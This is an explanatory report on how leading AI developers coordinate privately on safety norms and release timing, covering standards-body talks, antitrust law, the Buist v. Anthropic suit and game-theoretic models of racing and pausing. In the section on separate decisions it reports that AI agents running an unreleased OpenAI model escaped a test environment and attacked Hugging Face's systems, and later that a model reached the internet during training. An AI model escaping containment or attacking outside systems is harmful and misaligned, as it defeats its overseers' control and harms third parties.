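# Accountability for private coordination among AI developers on safety norms and release decisions

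## What AI developers coordinate on, and how private talks began

A handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and they compete for the same customers, researchers and investors. They also talk to one another about safety, warning each other of attacks on their models and working on common ways to test them. Since the summer of 2026, three of them (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) have discussed founding a body to write standards for the industry. Many of these conversations are private, which raises the question of whether outsiders can hold the companies accountable by making them explain what they have agreed, judging the explanation, and imposing consequences if it is poor.

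A frontier developer is a company that builds models at or near the highest level of capability. The Next Web counted five that do the vast majority of this work worldwide: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. The count leaves out Meta and every Chinese company, so five is a rough figure.

Most frontier developers publish a safety framework, a policy that lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Companies began publishing them voluntarily in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined later. When METR counted, twelve had published one.

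A framework works by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must apply stronger safeguards or stop. Anthropic had set one threshold at the point where a model could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When it released its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic had not established that the model had reached this threshold, but its tests could not rule it out. The company applied the stronger safeguards anyway, tightening security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and using filters to block conversations about building such weapons. People at Anthropic had to judge how much doubt was enough to require these safeguards.

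Anthropic then made a release decision, which is a choice about whether, when, to whom and with what safeguards to make a model available. It released Opus 4 to the public with the filters on. It could instead have limited the model to selected customers, or kept it inside the company until it had further test results.

Coordination means any arrangement that makes competitors' decisions depend on one another. It ranges from a shared list of attack techniques to a binding promise not to release a model.

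### Four objects of coordination

Developers coordinate, or propose to coordinate, on threat information, testing methods and norms, thresholds, and the timing or scope of releases. Outsiders can see some of these much better than others.

Developers coordinate most formally on threat information. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several of the developers set up in 2023, has an agreement under which members warn one another of dangers. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists what they share: flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards); threats from people trying to break into models or manipulate them; and "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm. These categories are public, but the information itself is confidential and goes only to member firms. The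 reason for confidentiality is obvious with jailbreaks, since publishing one would give people instructions for using it. It is less simple with capabilities, because a developer that tells another its new model can plan a serious cyberattack is giving a safety warning and also telling a competitor how far it has got.

Testing methods and norms are partly public. When Anthropic (2023) announced the Forum together with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the four companies promised a public library of solutions to support best practice across the industry. Less is public about the testing that developers do with the US government. The five developers in The Next Web's report all let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office in the Commerce Department, test their models before deployment. This testing is voluntary, and the office cannot block a release. In August 2026 the White House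 discussed a separate model-vetting framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish the document. Companies can submit a model up to 30 days before its release, according to a CNN report in Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, but the government has not disclosed which models qualify or how the review works. So a group of competitors knows testing rules that their customers and rivals outside the group cannot read.

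Readers can see the threshold in a company's published framework but cannot tell whether the company chose it alone or after hearing where its rivals meant to set theirs.

The timing and scope of releases is the most sensitive of the four. A model's launch is public, but developers almost always keep the deliberation behind its date confidential, as companies in any industry would. A delay also leaves customers without a product they would have bought. The public record contains proposals for coordinating releases but no known agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wants developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and concedes that some of this is "legally challenging" without government support. Amodei calls this aim pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities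 so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development.

### Chronology, 2023 to 2026

- 26 July 2023: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announce the Frontier Model Forum.
- 2025: All of the Forum's member firms sign the agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities.
- July 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google begin private talks on safety standards, by the account that an OpenAI spokesperson later gave to CNBC and that appears in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*.
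- 12 September 2026: Amodei publishes the call for pacing, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, endorse it.
- 29 September 2026: President Trump and executives of six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, as described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.
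- 30 November 2026: Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, propose in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers adopt shared standards, including limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

### The talks of July to September 2026

The private talks grew out of a public essay from July 2026, in which Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body to test advanced models before deployment. Industry would fund the body and the government would oversee it. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under federal supervision. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared his plan that month with those of the other two companies' leaders, and all three gave government a role. Amodei wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, able to block releases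 from its first day. Altman wanted a US-led international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The public heard little of what came next for about two months. Early in September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, wrote in a blog post that the company would work with others on voluntary standards "with or without government support", and that these would complement, not replace, mandatory federal safeguards. The Information revealed the talks in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, citing people familiar with the matter, and reported that they had started before Amodei's essay. CNN's sources said the same and named Hassabis's proposal as the catalyst. Representatives of the three companies declined to comment to CNN or did not respond.

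On 15 September Lehane confirmed the talks, which until then had been known only through unnamed sources, at a briefing in Washington. He said they went back "several weeks", according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal as *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC the same day that they had run since the July proposal. The two statements are compatible if "several weeks" can stretch back to July. Outsiders still had no official account of who attended, how often they met, or whether anyone had raised the release of a particular model.

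The best available evidence on that last point is indirect. Bloomberg reported, according to Asianet Newsable, that the discussions appeared to concern cooperation on safety and not a broader agreement to slow or halt development. Lehane also said that the three companies needed no antitrust waiver, which would exempt them from the law against restraints of competition. According to Business Today, he said in the same remarks that Anthropic had proposed such a waiver. Lehane and Amodei probably had different conduct in mind, though they seem to disagree about whether the same talks were legal. Lehane was speaking of safety discussions already under way, while Amodei's legal worry was about coordination that would affect the pace of development. But this distinction is only as reliable as the participants' account of what they discuss, because discussing how long testing should take is close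 to discussing when to release.

Meanwhile, the role of government was shrinking. In July the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had reportedly considered an independent AI regulator, modelled on FINRA, that would answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission. By mid-September, Business Today reported, Altman was telling OpenAI's employees that a standards body would have to be created without relying on the US government to lead. On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a plan for a body with no government oversight, which the companies hoped to launch by early 2027. According to the summary of that report in Stan (2026), *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the companies had first wanted federal oversight but gave up on it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside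 the administration. This account still depends on anonymous sources, and Stan's outlet said it had not verified it, but it fits what Lehane and Altman had been saying. If it is right, the companies went ahead without a government supervisor only after failing to get one.

Other developers had not joined in. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had reportedly advised Trump against the FINRA idea in a phone call over the summer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accusing the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. House Speaker Mike Johnson, by contrast, argued that the companies had no consensus on standards, knew far more about the subject than Congress did, and should meet with the government at once to work some out.

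The White House accord partly fulfilled Johnson's wish. Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it along with the three companies already in talks, and the signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Competitors who had been meeting on their own initiative now had Trump's encouragement, but they still had no regulator to report to. Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

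### One agreement, two descriptions

Suppose three developers agree in private that none of them will release a model above a certain level of hacking ability until a particular safeguard works. Each might have wanted to wait anyway, but a company that waits alone loses customers to those that don't, so each has a reason to release early. The agreement removes that reason. Amodei argues that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and that a coordinated slowdown gives developers time for safety work without any of them losing its commercial position. Lehane made a similar argument by comparing AI developers to airlines, which compete but also help each other on safety.

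To outsiders, the same agreement means that three companies have decided how much risk of a cyberattack the public should bear and how long everyone else waits for the model, including people who would have used it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. If the safeguard is expensive, it probably also puts smaller competitors at a disadvantage. Axios pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams for a complex certification process, while startups and open-source developers do not. Gomez's dispute is over who writes AI guardrails and whose interests they protect, not over whether AI needs them.

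A limit on the pace of AI development can benefit whoever is leading when it takes effect, whatever the leader's motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that an unrestrained race is a recipe for the worst outcomes, and is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine. But Karpf objects that Anthropic was ahead in the race, and preparing to sell shares to the public, when Amodei proposed slowing it.

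Amodei's answer to part of this is that slowing down would give society more time to deliberate about how to use the technology. Amodei also seems to have moved towards the critics on who should set the pace. In the September essay, companies would coordinate, with government support where the law stood in the way. By November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, was describing the same step as democratic governments and industry governing the pace together, and was proposing legislation. But extra time helps public deliberation only if the public knows what the companies have agreed and why. A private agreement could both prevent the race and settle the public's question, and outsiders could not tell which of the two it had mainly done.

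## When separate decisions become coordination

Two developers, A and B, each plan to release a model in March. In February, each company finds in testing that its model can break into a well-defended computer network, and postpones the release to June. An outsider sees two delays with the same stated reason. At least five different sequences of events could explain the delays, and competition law treats some of these sequences as ordinary business and others as possible cartels.

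A and B may have decided independently, each applying its own policy to its own results without knowing what the other was doing. Lawyers call similar behaviour without any agreement "parallel conduct". It should be common among frontier developers, because they build similar models by similar methods and can expect them to fail similar tests at about the same time. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes an independent decision that OpenAI made in July 2026. About 1,200 AI agents, most of them running an unreleased OpenAI model, had escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training and stopped work on its next model, which it had its own reasons to do whatever its competitors did.

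B may instead have imitated A. Suppose A had published a rule that it would not release a model with this level of hacking ability, and B had read the rule and adopted it. B's delay now depends on A's policy, but A asked for nothing, promised nothing and may not know that B adopted the rule. Imitation probably explains some of the resemblance among the safety frameworks that METR surveyed.

In public signalling, companies communicate with each other through public statements. Suppose A's chief executive says in an interview that A would hold its model until June if others held theirs, and B's chief executive posts that B feels the same way. The two have never spoken in private. Customers, investors and legislators have an interest in both statements, so each executive has a good reason to make them. But each has also told a competitor what their company would do and on what condition.

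A phone call is enough to exchange confidential information. A's head of safety tells B's that A's model has failed its test and will not come out before June. B makes no promise in return, but it now knows that it will not lose customers to A in the spring, so it has less to lose by waiting. The warning about the test might help B look for the same danger in its own model, but the release date does nothing for safety and is what changes B's commercial calculation.

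Finally, A and B may have an agreement in which each promises to wait until June, or until some safeguard works, because the other has promised too. They need not write it down or be able to enforce it.

If coordination means that competitors' decisions depend on one another, agreements count as coordination and independent decisions do not. With imitation, only the imitator's decision depends on the other's. Signalling and confidential exchange are harder to classify, and American and European law differ on when they count as coordination.

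### The American test: was there an agreement?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute against cartels, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. A company acting alone cannot violate section 1, even if it withholds its model for a year for a foolish reason. A court must find an agreement before it decides whether to condemn that agreement outright, under the per se rule, or to weigh its effects on competition, under the rule of reason.

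*Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (US Supreme Court, 2007) is the leading case on how much a plaintiff must show. Telephone and internet subscribers sued the large regional phone companies, alleging that the companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories. Their main evidence was that the companies had stayed out. They also quoted a chief executive who had said publicly that entering a neighbour's territory might make quick money, "but that doesn't make it right". The Court threw the case out because each company had its own reasons to stay in its territory, and a complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible, not merely conceivable.

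*Twombly* matters for private coordination because a judge can use its test to dismiss a case before discovery, the stage at which plaintiffs can demand internal emails and meeting notes. Plaintiffs therefore need some evidence of an agreement before they can make the companies produce the best evidence of it. The rule spares companies years of litigation over coincidences, but it also protects competitors who keep an agreement secret.

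To show that parallel conduct came from an agreement, plaintiffs usually point to what courts call plus factors, circumstances that make the conduct hard to explain otherwise. Typical ones are conduct that would hurt a company if it acted alone, a shared motive to collude, a sudden break with past practice, and a pattern of communication between the competitors. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, took a strict view of these factors in its 2015 *Musical Instruments* decision, holding that attending trade association meetings does not by itself suggest an illegal agreement.

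The failed tests greatly help A and B's defence because they gave each developer reasons to wait even if its competitor released. A developer that releases a model that has just failed a hacking test could face lawsuits, lose customers, or break its own published framework. Without the failed tests, two simultaneous delays might look like conduct against self-interest, since delay normally costs a developer revenue. The inference of coordination would be far stronger if B's model had passed and B had waited anyway. It would also be stronger if A and B had needed different repairs and still arrived at the same date in June.

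The phone call could count as a plus factor. A court could also examine an arrangement to exchange such information as an agreement in its own right, usually by weighing its effects. The most useful precedent for public signalling is *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), in which a cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors asking for terms that included minimum ticket prices. The letter named all eight as recipients, so each knew the others had received the same proposal. The distributors largely went along. The Supreme Court held that competitors can form a conspiracy by accepting an invitation to join a common plan, even without a prior agreement among themselves. An open letter to an industry, followed by replies and then matching conduct, has much the same structure.

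If B ignores A's offer, there is no agreement and section 1 does not apply. The Federal Trade Commission can still act against A, because it enforces a statute that bans unfair methods of competition, which it reads to cover invitations to collude. In 2010 it settled with the truck rental company U-Haul after alleging that U-Haul's chief executive had used a call with investors to invite a competitor, Budget, to raise prices. The public setting did not prevent the case. But only the Commission can enforce that statute, so a subscriber who sues a developer for publicly inviting others to collude has to show that somebody accepted.

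### The European test: did contact reduce uncertainty?

EU law also forbids agreements that restrict competition, but it extends the ban to a wider category called concerted practices. In the 1972 *Dyestuffs* judgment, the European Court of Justice described a concerted practice as coordination that stops short of an agreement but knowingly replaces the risks of competition with practical cooperation. Each company must decide for itself what it will do in the market. It may watch its competitors and adapt to what they do, including by imitating them, but it may not have contact with them that removes the uncertainty about what they will do next.

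A single contact can be enough to establish coordination under EU law. *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009) concerned one meeting at which Dutch mobile operators discussed cutting payments to dealers. The Court presumed that companies that stay in the market after such an exchange take account of what they heard. B would therefore face more legal risk in the EU than in the United States for taking A's call. An American plaintiff would have to show that the call was part of an agreement, or that the exchange itself harmed competition. A European authority could presume that B took account of the release date A disclosed, unless B showed that it had distanced itself from the exchange or ignored what it heard. The authority would still have to show that the contact had the object or effect of restricting competition. A warning about a dangerous capability, with no other information exchanged, probably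 would not meet that test.

European law is less settled on signalling. In the 1993 *Wood Pulp* judgment, the Court did not treat producers' public price announcements as an infringement in themselves, and it held that parallel prices prove coordination only if nothing else plausibly explains them. Yet the European Commission later pursued fourteen container shipping lines for announcing intended price rises, often weeks ahead, in a form that was much more useful to competitors than to customers. It closed the case in 2016, when the lines made binding commitments to change their practice without admitting wrongdoing. By the Commission's standard, it matters whether A's interview gives customers information they can use. Customers can use the statement "Our model failed a hacking test and will come out in June", but "We would wait if others waited" is of interest mainly to B.

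### Safety frameworks that depend on rivals

Several developers have written sentences of this second kind into their safety frameworks.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework recommends its safeguards to the whole industry and warns that whether Google adopts them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a footnote similar to OpenAI's clause. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it promised to delay development if it both considered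 itself the leader in the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

There is a prudent reason for all of these. If B offers everyone a model that helps people build biological weapons, A has less reason to keep its filters, because anyone with bad intentions will use B's model and the filters will stop very little. Anthropic's condition about leadership follows similar reasoning, since a company that pauses while it is behind may fall further behind without changing anything else.

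But competitors can also learn from a published condition how the company will respond to them. Similarly, a shop's promise to match any lower price seems to benefit customers, but it also lets rival shops know that a price cut will win them no business, and economists have long suspected that such promises keep prices up. OpenAI's clause could work in the same way and discourage a competitor from cutting safeguards to get ahead. It could also encourage such cuts, by reassuring the competitor that OpenAI will partly lower its own safeguards in response. Google's sentence comes closest to an invitation, since Google is in effect saying that it will do this if others do.

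The companies seem more likely to have written these clauses out of prudence than by agreement, and a court should not infer an agreement from them. The companies address their frameworks to governments and customers as well as to one another, and California has required large developers to publish theirs since January 2026. But the clauses are difficult to apply in practice because they require information about competitors. OpenAI has to confirm what a competitor's model can do and how well the competitor protects it. Anthropic has to know whether it is ahead, which depends partly on models that others have not released. The easiest way to find out is to ask. So even a clause that a company can apply alone on paper gives it a reason to seek confidential information from its competitors, and outsiders cannot tell from the framework whether it did.

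### *Buist v. Anthropic*

A court in San Francisco now has to decide whether the events of September 2026 were separate decisions or coordination. On 18 September, six days after Amodei published his essay calling for pacing, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI). Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* identifies the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California. They want to represent everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) gives the fullest account of the complaint. The complaint's single claim, under section 1, is that the four companies restrained output and quality by agreeing to slow the improvement of their competing products. The plaintiffs ask for an injunction and treble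 damages, three times the loss they can prove.

The plaintiffs object to what the complaint calls a "shortcut", in which the companies replace individual accountability with collective restraint. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes the complaint's central line, that the law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". The plaintiffs accept that any of the companies may slow down on its own, as Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They also do not say that the safety fears are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, told the agency that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between these companies control its safety.

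The theory of the case is offer and acceptance, with Amodei's essay as the offer. The essay appeared on the morning of 12 September and called for "industry-wide coordination". By the complaint's account, Musk shared it within about an hour with the words "Dario is right". Altman posted that he agreed on the need "to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would take the plan's first step. Hassabis called the essay the right path forward and connected it to the standards body he had proposed in July. Two days later, Altman added that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also responded publicly but did not endorse the call. Meta is not a defendant.

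The complaint also describes earlier, less visible events. It cites a July 2026 statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, and it alleges that a working group of company representatives has met regularly since that month. Accounts differ on who made the statement. Levine writes that the complaint attributes it to executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* says that the labs themselves signed it. Huamani describes the signatories as high-ranking employees of several labs. This description is more careful but helps the plaintiffs less, because an employee who signs an open letter does not necessarily commit the employer.

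The statement also asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. US law generally protects competitors who lobby together, and Huamani notes that the plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. The July statement is therefore poor evidence of a private pact, but it is better evidence of motive, because senior people put in writing that a company would find it hard to slow down alone. That comes close to conceding that slowing down without an agreement would go against the company's interests.

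The plaintiffs also use the companies' legal caution as evidence against them. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver, and Altman had answered that OpenAI need not wait for one. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs treat the request as proof that the companies understood their conduct as coordination, and the decision to go ahead as proof of intent. This is probably unfair to both men. People ask for waivers when the law is unclear, and in the sentence the plaintiffs rely on, Altman was speaking of work to give the public confidence in safety, which could include plenty that no competition authority would object to.

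#### Proof of agreement

The complaint is stronger than the one in *Twombly* because it cites an express proposal, replies within hours and admitted meetings. It is weaker on what the other companies accepted. Holland & Knight describes Amodei's plan as three escalating steps, the first of which is to give independent evaluators employee-like access inside each company. Altman committed OpenAI to that step, but a company can admit evaluators without slowing down. Agreeing that the frontier needs pacing is a shared opinion that doesn't specify a rate, a date or a model. In *Interstate Circuit*, the distributors received specific terms and then carried them out, and nothing comparable has yet come to light here. The admitted meetings involved Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so the case against SpaceXAI, by Levine's account, rests largely on Musk's three-word post.

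These gaps would matter less under the European test. An authority could ask whether each company had learned from the statements and meetings together that the others would not race ahead, without having to find terms that anyone had accepted.

#### Injury to subscribers

Antitrust plaintiffs normally point to a price increase. These plaintiffs argue that the price stayed the same while the product became worse than it would have been under competition, which they call a "quality-adjusted overcharge". The idea is coherent, because people buy these subscriptions partly for continuing improvements. But the loss would be hard to measure, because somebody would have to estimate how good Claude or Gemini would have been by a given month without any agreement, and then put a dollar value on the difference.

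The subscribers also concede a timing problem in their complaint. If the companies made their agreement in September, and models take months to develop, subscribers had not yet received a slower product when they sued. OpenAI's pause in July makes causation even harder to prove, since the escaped agents, rather than Amodei's essay, might have caused a later delay at OpenAI. The request for an injunction therefore looks stronger than the request for damages, because the law allows an injunction against a threatened loss, while damages require one that has already happened.

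#### The defendants' answers and the state of the case

None of the four companies had commented when the first reports appeared, and their formal responses were due in mid-October. The only defence reported in the press is procedural. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and to invoke arbitration, which would have taken its part of the dispute out of open court. The plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*), and by 16 November the judge had refused to let the company split off (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The closest thing to an answer on the merits is still a remark by Chris Lehane of OpenAI, three days before the suit, that the safety talks needed no waiver.

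At the start of December 2026, the court had not certified a class, and no ruling had been reported on whether the public statements could amount to an agreement. The October calendar set the first case conference for 23 December. Meanwhile, the White House accord had given the companies another reason to meet. Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026) calls it a paradox that the government summoned the same companies to regulate themselves but gave them no immunity for doing so.

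#### Openness as evidence

Cartel cases usually depend on a leaked email or a participant's confession, but the *Buist* complaint has neither. Stan found no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes in it, and every fact comes from an executive's public statement or a press report. The complaint presents its reliance on public sources as a strength, describing the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

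The result is awkward for anyone who wants developers to explain themselves. Amodei published the plan, the reasons for it and the legal doubts about it, and the plaintiffs based their case on the text. If the same executives had settled the matter by telephone, the subscribers would have had little evidence beyond some delayed models, and *Twombly* would probably have ended the suit. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, quoted by Clubic, thinks the companies put themselves in a difficult position by their wording. They could have stressed joint work on safety protocols and let slower releases follow. That may be sound legal advice, but a company that took it could still slow down with its competitors while telling the public less about it.

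Silence is also risky, because a court that later discovers secret meetings will judge them more harshly than a public essay. The public statements may also lead to disclosure of the private talks. If the judge finds the complaint plausible, the plaintiffs can demand the agendas, messages and notes of the working group that they say has met since July, and the companies will have to explain to a court what they discussed.

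## Joint limits on releases: what they could gain and how they could fail

The subscribers in *Buist* treat a joint slowdown as something the companies take from their customers. Developers who want one say that it would stop a race to the bottom, an argument with four premises:

1. Safety work takes time, so a developer that does more of it releases later.
2. A developer that releases later than its rivals loses customers, staff and investment.
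3. Waiting alone removes little of the danger, because a rival will release a similar model anyway.
4. No developer can be confident that the others will wait.

If all four hold, every developer releases earlier than it would like, even though they would all prefer that everyone waited. Amanda Askell and colleagues called this a collective action problem in a 2019 paper on cooperation between AI developers. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) uses their paper to explain why a single company's pause would achieve little.

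Most of the evidence for the second premise comes from the companies themselves. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had paused work in September "at a real competitive cost". According to Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026), an internal OpenAI model had reached the internet during training because of a fault in the network filters, and the company resumed training 11 days later. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding back its model Mythos from February to June. Companies that want a common rule have a reason to stress such losses. Investors seemed less worried. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning its latest delay was reported, but this is weak evidence because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

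The third premise fits misuse better than accidents. If A withholds its model, attackers can use B's instead. But when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI could remove that particular danger by pausing its own training, whatever its competitors did.

To support the fourth premise, Felstead cites the 2023 open letter that asked all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused, which Felstead attributes to mistrust. Another possible explanation is that developers saw little benefit in pausing. Amodei now writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. A company that believed this would have kept going even if it had trusted every other developer.

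### Two games with different remedies

Suppose companies A and B each choose between releasing a model now and delaying it for more safety work. The payoffs below are invented and cover everything each company cares about, including avoiding a disaster.

| What happens | A's payoff in a prisoner's dilemma | A's payoff in an assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both delay | 3 | 3 |
| A releases, B delays | 4 | 2 |
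| A delays, B releases | 0 | 0 |
| Both release | 1 | 1 |

B faces the same payoffs with the roles reversed. In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by releasing, whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B delays, and 1 instead of 0 if B releases. The same is true for B, so both release and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by delaying. Promising to delay doesn't change this, because each company still gains by breaking the promise. But if early release carried a penalty of more than 1, through fines or lost business, delaying would be the better choice whatever the other company did.

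A and B could also enforce the deal themselves if they expect to face the same choice with every new model. Suppose each threatens to release early in every later round if the other cheats once. With these payoffs, the threat is enough to deter cheating as long as both developers value each round at least a third as much as the one before it. But each must be able to tell when the other has cheated, and both must expect later rounds that matter to them. A developer that expects the next model to start building its own successors has little reason to expect such rounds.

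Changing the lone releaser's payoff from 4 to 2 turns the dilemma into an assurance game. The payoff might be lower because a company that released alone would take all the blame for an accident, or because its leaders fear the danger more than they want the market. A now prefers to delay if B delays (3 against 2) and to release if B releases (1 against 0). Both may still release out of mistrust. But A should delay if it thinks B is more likely than not to delay, so the companies need good evidence about each other but don't need penalties.

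It is hard to tell which game the developers are playing. According to Felstead, Anthropic's research institute wrote in 2026 that the company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A company in an assurance game would say that, but so would one in a prisoner's dilemma, because the promise requires nothing of it until the others act. Tech Trenches dismissed it as "a pledge that never has to be kept". The game could also change over time, since a lone release worth 2 today might be worth 4 if the lead it brings becomes more valuable.

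### The public's share

Both games include only A and B. We now assume that the two companies agree on one limit and keep to it, and we add the public's losses from accidents, misuse and delay.

| Agreed delay | A and B together | Public, if the model is dangerous | Public, if the model is useful and fairly safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | −10 | −2 |
| Three months | 6 | −7 | −7 |
| Nine months | 4 | −4 | −18 |

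A and B will choose a three-month delay in either case, because a short delay spares them the worst of the race and a long one costs them sales. If the model is dangerous, nine months would be better for the public, and for society as a whole once the companies' gains are included (0 against −1 for three months). If the model is useful and fairly safe, no delay would be best for both the public and society as a whole (0 against −1 for three months).

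A joint limit can suit the companies that set it and still be too weak or too strict. Outsiders could not tell which from the limit alone, because a three-month limit would look the same in both cases. They would need to know what the companies had learned about the model and what other limits they had considered.

### When knowledge of a rival makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first transformative AI. In the model, the danger can increase when teams know more about one another's capabilities.

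In the model, each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, since precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the winner's safety level. If the AI is unsafe, everyone suffers a disaster. The teams also have a degree of enmity, which measures how much they dislike a rival's safe victory. At maximum enmity, they consider it as bad as a disaster.

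In one example, two teams have maximum enmity and capabilities that can fall anywhere between 0 and 2. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose full safety and the risk of disaster is zero. If each knows only its own, the risk rises to one in three. If each knows both, it rises to five in twelve, or about 42%.

The last figure is high because a leader who knows the size of its lead will choose only as much safety as the lead covers. Suppose A is ahead by 0.3. If A chose a safety level above 0.3, B could overtake it by dropping almost all its precautions. A therefore chooses 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster. Without knowing the gap, a team can't tell when cutting safety would change who wins.

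Real developers test their own models, so the useful comparison is between one in three and 42%. But shared knowledge can be safer than private knowledge in the same model if there is less enmity and the teams' capabilities differ less. More enmity and more teams generally increase the danger. The model also leaves out agreements, so it describes only how information affects an unrestrained race.

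Developers can warn one another about a faulty training method without revealing much about who is ahead, but a release date or a capability score shows a rival how large a developer's lead is. A joint limit still requires some information of this kind, because the companies have to know whether everyone is complying. They could give their scores to an outside body that tells them only which companies are within the limit. Sharing scores before agreeing on a limit, or without ever agreeing on one, is the riskiest approach.

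### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out the most detailed scheme for a joint limit in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). It has five steps:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers receive notice of the failure and pause related work.
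4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability and put adequate precautions in place.
5. Developers resume the paused work only after meeting certain safety thresholds.

If A's model fails a hacking test, A stops under its own policy in step 2, much as its safety framework might already require. In step 3 B stops as well, although B's model has not failed anything. This protects A from falling behind B for being honest. But because one bad result can halt several companies, everyone in the scheme has a reason to hope that nobody tests too thoroughly. A narrow definition of "related" work would also let B carry on with a slightly different method, while a broad one might stop research that has nothing to do with hacking.

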